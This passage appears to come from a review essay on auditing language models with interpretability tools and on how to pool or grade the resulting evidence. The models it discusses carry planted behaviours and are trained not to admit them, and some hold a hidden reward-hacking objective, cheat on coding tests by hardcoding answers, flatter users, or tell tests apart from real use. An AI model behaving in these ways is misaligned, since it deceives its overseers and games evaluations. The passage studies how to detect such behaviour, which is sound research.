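The helper was another language model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Without it, the same three tools added nothing on average. But the limit on the agent's work did not count tool outputs, so an agent with a helper also saw far more of the target's text. The comparison therefore can't show whether any benefit came from better use of a tool or from more data.

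White-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed effects. Steering towards honesty was the most harmful. Activation oracles and another form of steering each beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall. The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers trained the target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to admit it | Change in success with white-box tools |
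|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating evasive replies | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Imitating evasive replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Evasive replies, with confessions as bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Evasive replies, with confessions as bad examples | −3.8 points |

On the last kind of target, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. An investigator who had tested the tools only on the first kind would wrongly expect them to help on the others. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a model that picked up a bad behaviour by accident.

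### A case where sparse features helped

One target was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The default agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 of 16 when it had sparse autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and found that it opposed regulation of AI more than other regulation.

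A difference this large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers picked this case to illustrate a success. The target was also one of 12 models they had used while tuning their tools. The agent didn't need sparse features specifically, since activation oracles led to success in 14 attempts and two of the tools with helpers led to success in 15.

Here, the features gave the investigator an idea of what to ask the model, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion. The investigator didn't need to know the features' error rates, because a false lead would only have wasted some questions. In the running example, the investigator already has the hypothesis and needs to know how much each result supports it, so the error rates matter much more.

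### Why evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. They give three explanations.

The agent often made little use of its tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway.

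Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the reports that were unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

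If a model is equally likely to confess whether or not it has the fault, its confession has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an investigator's estimate. In the running example, an investigator with positive results from the probe and attribution puts H at 75%. Treating such a confession as if it had a ratio of 4 would wrongly raise this to 92%.

Agents still had difficulty turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming competitions and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but agents mistook it for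 flattery. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues add that agents sometimes fail to combine tool outputs when the right hypothesis depends on it.

A likelihood ratio compares only hypotheses that the investigator has already thought of. If the true explanation isn't among them, more evidence may just raise the probability of a wrong one.

### Auditing games and repeated investigations

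In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and others in which the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of four human teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

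Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an attempt to get around this by giving the same game to an AI agent with several tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to its successes, but it tended to fixate on its first ideas. The researchers then ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

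This is the largest gain from combining evidence in any of these studies, although it came from repeating investigations rather than adding tools. It may also be smaller than it looks, because four investigations with independent 13% chances of success would include at least one success 43% of the time. Running many investigations should therefore have done better than 42% if their failures were independent and the final agent could recognise a correct finding. One of these conditions probably did not hold. Investigations that start from the same model and tools may reach the same wrong conclusion, or the final agent may overlook a correct report among many wrong ones.

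Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training a behaviour into a model can leave unusually clear traces, so a tool that finds planted behaviours may not find natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

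The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict their results. The agent saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and gave the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that had helped with planted behaviours: activation oracles, translations of activations into English, or sparse autoencoder features.

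None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, and this held for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies. The tools changed the agent's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. Their outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Among the changes that affected the behaviour, the translations stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

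This matters for H, which is also a claim about what an answer depends on. But the agent's tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because they would come too close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. They also didn't test the gradient attribution that had helped in Pando. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from activation readings alone, but not conclusions from every kind of tool.

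### The case for combining tools

Researchers have long suspected that they learn too little from their tools by using them separately. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that researchers normally study interpretability techniques in isolation, and explored interfaces that combine them.

The main argument for combining tools is that each misses different things. One tool can also narrow the search for another. For example, a probe can find a direction for an intervention to change. People who favour combining tools also point to other parts of engineering, where progress often comes from combining known methods. In 2017, for instance, a game-playing system called Rainbow combined existing improvements to one learning algorithm and outperformed each of them.

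Rainbow's developers could see whether an addition raised the system's score. An investigator studying an unfamiliar model has no such score, so a harmful tool can go unnoticed. AuditBench's results suggest that this is a real danger, since several tools lowered the success rate of an agent that was free to ignore them.

There is some evidence that the agent has different blind spots with and without Petri's reports. It found one AuditBench behaviour, agreeing with users even when they were wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts with the reports and 17 of 64 without. It found another, withholding information that might help users harm animals, in 37 attempts with the reports and 60 without. If an investigator runs two attempts and keeps both sets of guesses, we can calculate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent and all versions of a target are equally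 hard.

| Attempts | Agreeing with users | Protecting animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two without Petri | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| One with and one without | 74% | 97% | 85% |
| Two with Petri | 87% | 82% | 85% |

Mixing the tools is much better than running the default agent twice, but no better on average than using Petri twice. Evaluations should therefore compare an extra tool with an extra attempt as well as with no change. Mixing still has an advantage across all 14 behaviours, because the investigator can't know in advance which approach suits the target.

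Pando gives less support to the idea that adding signals helps. Attribution was useful, but most of the other tools carried almost no information about the rule, and no method of pooling can turn several such results into strong evidence. I therefore think the best argument for combining tools is a narrow one, that one tool can suggest a hypothesis and a different one can test it. The regulation example worked this way, though the test was ordinary questioning rather than a second interpretability tool.

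### What these experiments leave untested

Most of these studies compare tools rather than ways of pooling their results, so they don't show whether an investigator with three results should multiply the likelihood ratios, use the cautious rule or fit weights. The automated search in Pando and Anthropic's agents both combined signals, but in each case a language model weighed the evidence informally. AuditBench also counted an attempt as successful if any of ten guesses was right, so it didn't test whether the agent had the right degree of confidence in each guess.

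Researchers could run a direct test with the Pando models and code, which Zhong and colleagues have released. Each claim tested would be that a particular field is in a model's hidden rule. The 240 models that give no reasons have ten fields each, which makes 2,400 claims, 600 true and 1,800 false. Researchers could use some of the models to measure how often the tools are wrong about the same claims, then compare the pooling rules on the rest.

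Researchers could start with RelP and plain gradients, which detect fields in the rule with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85. Assuming normally distributed scores, combining the two would raise the AUROC to 0.95 if their errors are independent, but plain gradients would add nothing if the errors have a correlation of 0.81. A high correlation is plausible because both methods use gradients, but Zhong and colleagues don't report the correlation.

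## Grading evidence instead of pooling it

Some researchers prefer not to report a single number because there is so little evidence about which pooling rule works best. They propose grading the evidence, or stating what a claim depends on and what would refute it.

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about circuits, favors grading evidence over pooling it into a score. It is a 2026 website whose main pages name no authors. Its *Verdicts* objects that a score such as 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence supports, and its *Design Principles* adds that a score hides where the gaps are. For example, a circuit with strong causal evidence from a single model could get the same score as one with moderate evidence from two families of models.

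Pooling can also discard what several results mean together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. When a mouse prepares to move, neurons on both sides of one brain region become active. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern of activity soon returned. When they silenced both sides, it did not return before the end of the waiting period. Separately, the first result suggests that one side is unnecessary, and the second suggests that the region is necessary. Together, they suggest that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

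This is a good argument against pooling everything into one claim, but not against using probabilities. A Bayesian could treat each possible arrangement of the two sides as a separate hypothesis and reach the same conclusion.

### Five grades

Mechanistic Validity gives each claim one of five grades. Each grade requires everything the lower grades require, plus further evidence. The last column shows how many of the 13 published claims in its *Case Studies* received each grade.

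| Grade | Main additional requirements | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could turn out to be false, and at least one measurement | 3 |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does | 7 |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour by itself, and disrupting it has much less effect on unrelated behaviours | 0 |
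| Triangulated | Methods that fail for different reasons agree, and the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another size of model | 1 |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers can explain every component and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction | 2 |

Both "Validated" claims concern toy models. A claim can also be "Disconfirmed", or "Underdetermined" if the evidence is about equally likely under competing explanations.

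A claim's weakest area limits its grade, so unreliable measurements keep it at "Proposed" however strong the causal evidence is. When an investigator multiplies likelihood ratios, by contrast, a strong result can make up for a weak one. In the running example, three positive results give H a probability of 84% when attribution and the circuit search overlap. But if nobody has compared the effect of removing the circuit with that of removing random components, H is still only "Proposed". This grade is compatible with the 84% because it records which tests H has passed, whereas the probability also depends on the prior. So a grade, like a certainty factor, can't be read as a probability.

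### Triangulation

Mechanistic Validity's "Triangulated" grade (*Verdict Tier 4*) deals most directly with shared error. It requires methods whose failure modes don't overlap, so that a flaw in one leaves the others' evidence intact. Using two variants of activation patching counts as replication, not triangulation. The framework also assigns more confidence to the **robust core**, the components that every method finds, than to components that only some methods find.

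To see why the failure modes matter, suppose that 20 of a model's 100 components belong to a mechanism, and that two search methods each find 12 of those 20 and wrongly include 8 of the other 80.

| Components reported | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one method | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| By both, with independent errors | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| By both, with identical false alarms | 7.2 | 8 | 47% |

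If the methods' errors are independent, the core that both methods find is much more reliable than either method's list, though it misses almost two-thirds of the mechanism. If the methods make the same false alarms, the core is less reliable than either list. A grader who awards "Triangulated" is therefore judging how dependent the errors are, as a Bayesian does, but doesn't have to say how much dependence would change the conclusion.

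The site Mechanistic Validity has trouble applying its own rules. Its *Case Study* uses the label "Causally suggestive" for the circuit of 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and others found for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name when researchers replace all other components' activations with averages, but less than 50% under other kinds of replacement. The *Case Study* estimates an overlap of 0.61 between the components found by activation patching and those found by examining the model's weights.

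Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* reports an overlap of about 0 between a circuit found from the weights and one found by attribution patching, and calls the claim "Underdetermined". *Verdict Tier 4* lists the circuit's robust core as "Triangulated", because a manual analysis and two automated searches agree on it. The claim about the core is narrower, so it could deserve a higher grade, but all three methods depend largely on activation patching or an approximation to it, and Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* doesn't count agreement within one family of methods.

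These 13 cases also can't show how often a claim with a given grade is true, because researchers don't know the right answer for most of them. They could find out by grading claims about models with planted behaviours. If 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones reached "Triangulated", for example, the grade would have a likelihood ratio of 12, and an investigator could use that ratio in Bayes' theorem.

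The framework cites medicine's GRADE system, introduced in 2004, as a precedent. Reviewers using GRADE rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and they lower the rating for stated reasons such as inconsistent results or indirect evidence. By this standard, a probe provides only indirect evidence for H. A GRADE rating describes how certain reviewers are about an estimated treatment effect, and they normally report it alongside the estimate, not in place of it.

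### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

Another approach is to decide before an experiment which result would count against the claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested this on models that received multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. The hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the hint in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

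A model might still use its representation of the hint while writing an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence of this and paired each with a control that removes the hint's identity but keeps as much else as possible the same.

| Apparent evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for any text | Equally important components of the same kind in the same layers |
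| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint |
| A direction in the activations identifies the hint, and editing along it has an effect | The fitting procedure tends to find influential directions | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

In the strongest case, a direction identified the hint very accurately (R² = 0.95), and editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But editing along a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. An investigator who had used only the random direction as a control would have reported a positive result.

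None of the evidence from the three main models was sufficient once Eftekharizadeh applied the controls. The fourth model passed one test, but the edits compared in that test differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and these problems, and left the criterion unchanged.

Fixing the criterion in advance prevents investigators from trying tools until one supports their hypothesis. Eftekharizadeh set aside test questions and analysed them only once for each method. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud also proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data.

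Under Eftekharizadeh's standard, failing a control means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the hint in a way that the experiment couldn't detect. This caution is sensible, but the label discards some information. Suppose a test is positive for 30% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.95, or 0.74, which lowers a prior of 20% to 16%. That is weak evidence against the claim, but several independent negative results could add up to stronger evidence.

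### Disclosing assumptions

Each of these standards requires researchers to know what their conclusions assume. *Position*, the May 2026 paper by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, concerns **identification assumptions**, the conditions under which a result would establish a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant.

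Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, but three analysed how sensitive their results were. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Only two clearly separated these issues, and both mainly critiqued existing methods.

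The researchers chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Two people then coded another sample of 30 and again recorded no dedicated sections. But they read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

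The proposed remedy is still useful for combining tools. Researchers would say whether their claim is causal, list its assumptions by number, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. If the lists for attribution and a circuit search both include "the gradient estimates are accurate", a reader can see that the two methods may share errors.

### Graphs of claims

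In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose tracking such assumptions on a public platform. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare.

On the proposed platform, a researcher could link a claim to the experiments, plots and other claims it depends on. People or AI agents could give each claim a score, and a change in one score would update the others. If someone refuted an assumption, the claims that relied on it would become doubtful, and anyone following those claims would get a warning. Lan and colleagues intend the scores as suggestions for people to check. They have not yet gathered users.

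The scores could repeat the modularity error in certainty factors. Suppose an attribution score and a circuit both support a claim, and both depend on the premise that the gradient estimates are sound, which has a probability of 0.8. If the premise is true, each piece of support independently holds with a probability of 0.9. If it is false, neither holds. The claim holds if at least one piece of support does.

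| How the graph calculates the claim's score | Two pieces of support | Four pieces of support |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece passes on its own score, as if independent | 92% | 99.4% |
| All pieces connect to one shared premise | 79% | 80% |

The correct figure can't exceed 80%, because all the support fails if the premise is false. A graph that passes on only individual scores can produce a higher figure.

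A method that passes updates only from premises to conclusions would also handle bad news incorrectly. If someone shows that the attribution evidence doesn't hold, the probability that the gradients are sound should fall from 80% to 29%, and the probability that the circuit evidence holds should fall from 72% to 26%. Under this method, the probability for the circuit evidence would stay at 72%.

Lan and colleagues say that updates should follow the "conditional dependence structure", which would prevent both errors if the graph contained it. A single score for each claim and a "weak" or "strong" label for each link don't provide enough information to specify that structure. The graph would need to be a belief network that includes the shared premises and the probability of each result given them.

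An appendix suggests a different method, **probabilistic soft logic**, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. A rule such as "if A, then H" carries a penalty if H's value is lower than A's, and the computer finds the values with the lowest total penalty. The appendix outlines how this method might assess whether a circuit is minimal, but doesn't apply it to data. The inputs would include how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, and the outputs would include a degree of minimality and a letter grade.

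In soft logic, a value of 0.9 is a degree of truth, so it could mean that the circuit is nearly minimal rather than that it has a 90% chance of being minimal. Soft logic can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose A has a value of 0.8, one rule pulls H towards A's value, and a default rule with the same weight pulls H towards 0. With squared penalties, H gets a value of 0.4. Adding an exact copy of the rule from A raises H to 0.53, and adding another raises it to 0.6. Fitting the rules' weights together could correct for this, but only with enough claims whose truth is known.

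The appendix also mentions Dempster-Shafer theory as an alternative, but it doesn't explain how to apply it or include it in the table of candidate systems. The table does include causal Bayesian networks, which are better suited to shared premises.

Any such graph also depends on accurate reports of the experiments. Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check an explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. A toy explanation passed eight and failed the two on repeated runs and tie-breaking. This tool checks only the text of the explanation. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that also runs the code. On 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by AI agents, it agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of judgements. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator couldn't run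 the code or could read only the report.

Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and only one assessed each project, so the study doesn't show how often human evaluators would agree. Even so, a claim graph built from written reports alone would probably include many results that another researcher couldn't reproduce.

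### Numbers in safety assurance

Engineers have had a similar dispute about assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. The running example has the same limitation, since it shows how the calculations work but not whether they would be right about a real model.

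Graydon and Holloway also found counterexamples to published methods. A counterexample to simple averaging is easy to construct. Suppose an argument must show that engineers have dealt with 20 hazards, and we have 99% confidence that they dealt with 19 of them but no evidence for the last. The average is 94%, even though nothing supports the claim that the system is safe from all 20. A weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest confidence, would give 0%.

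Some specialists still calculate probabilities but limit what they use them for. In its slides, the security company NCC Group (2024) says the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdicts". Evaluators then give their overall judgement in a written report. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) likewise argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single attribute or measurement.

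One method on NCC Group's slides is a conservative sum of doubts. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50%. Confidence in the argument is therefore at least 50%, however the claims depend on each other. It would be about 60% if they were independent and 95% if they always failed together. This method avoids guessing about dependence, but the resulting range can be too wide to be useful.

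### Grades, ranges and point estimates

The best argument for numbers over grades is that people can compare them with a decision threshold. Suppose relying on a misleading safety test would be ten times as bad for a developer as repeating the test. The developer should then repeat the test if the probability that it is misleading exceeds 10%. The developer can't compare a grade like "causally suggestive" with that threshold unless someone has measured how often claims with that grade are true.

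The table shows three ways to report the running example, assuming that removing the circuit had a larger effect than removing random components.

| Report on H | What a decision-maker can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Causally suggestive" | Identify the next test needed | How probable H is |
| 78% to 96% | Act if the whole range is on one side of the threshold | Which values in the range are more likely |
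| 84% | Compare it with any threshold | How much it depends on guesses |

If H makes the safety test misleading, the range is enough to justify repeating the test, because even its low end of 78% is far above 10%. But suppose the developer will publicly attribute the model's good behaviour to test awareness only if H is at least 90% probable. The estimate of 84% is below that threshold, but the range extends above it. The estimate assumes that when H is false and attribution has already given a false alarm, the circuit search also gives one 40% of the time. If that rate were 20%, the probability of H would be 91%, and the developer would make the announcement. A developer who saw only the 84% wouldn't know that measuring this one rate could reverse the decision.

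Ordinary wording can leave out even more. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 usefully separates what the model encodes (it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use) from what it does with that information (modest effects so far). But "seem" could mean a probability of 60% or 95%, and "largely" could mean that the model distinguishes them on most prompts or that it does so imperfectly on every prompt. A developer could make such a conclusion more useful by reporting the error rates behind the first claim and the smallest effect on behaviour that its experiments could have detected for the second.
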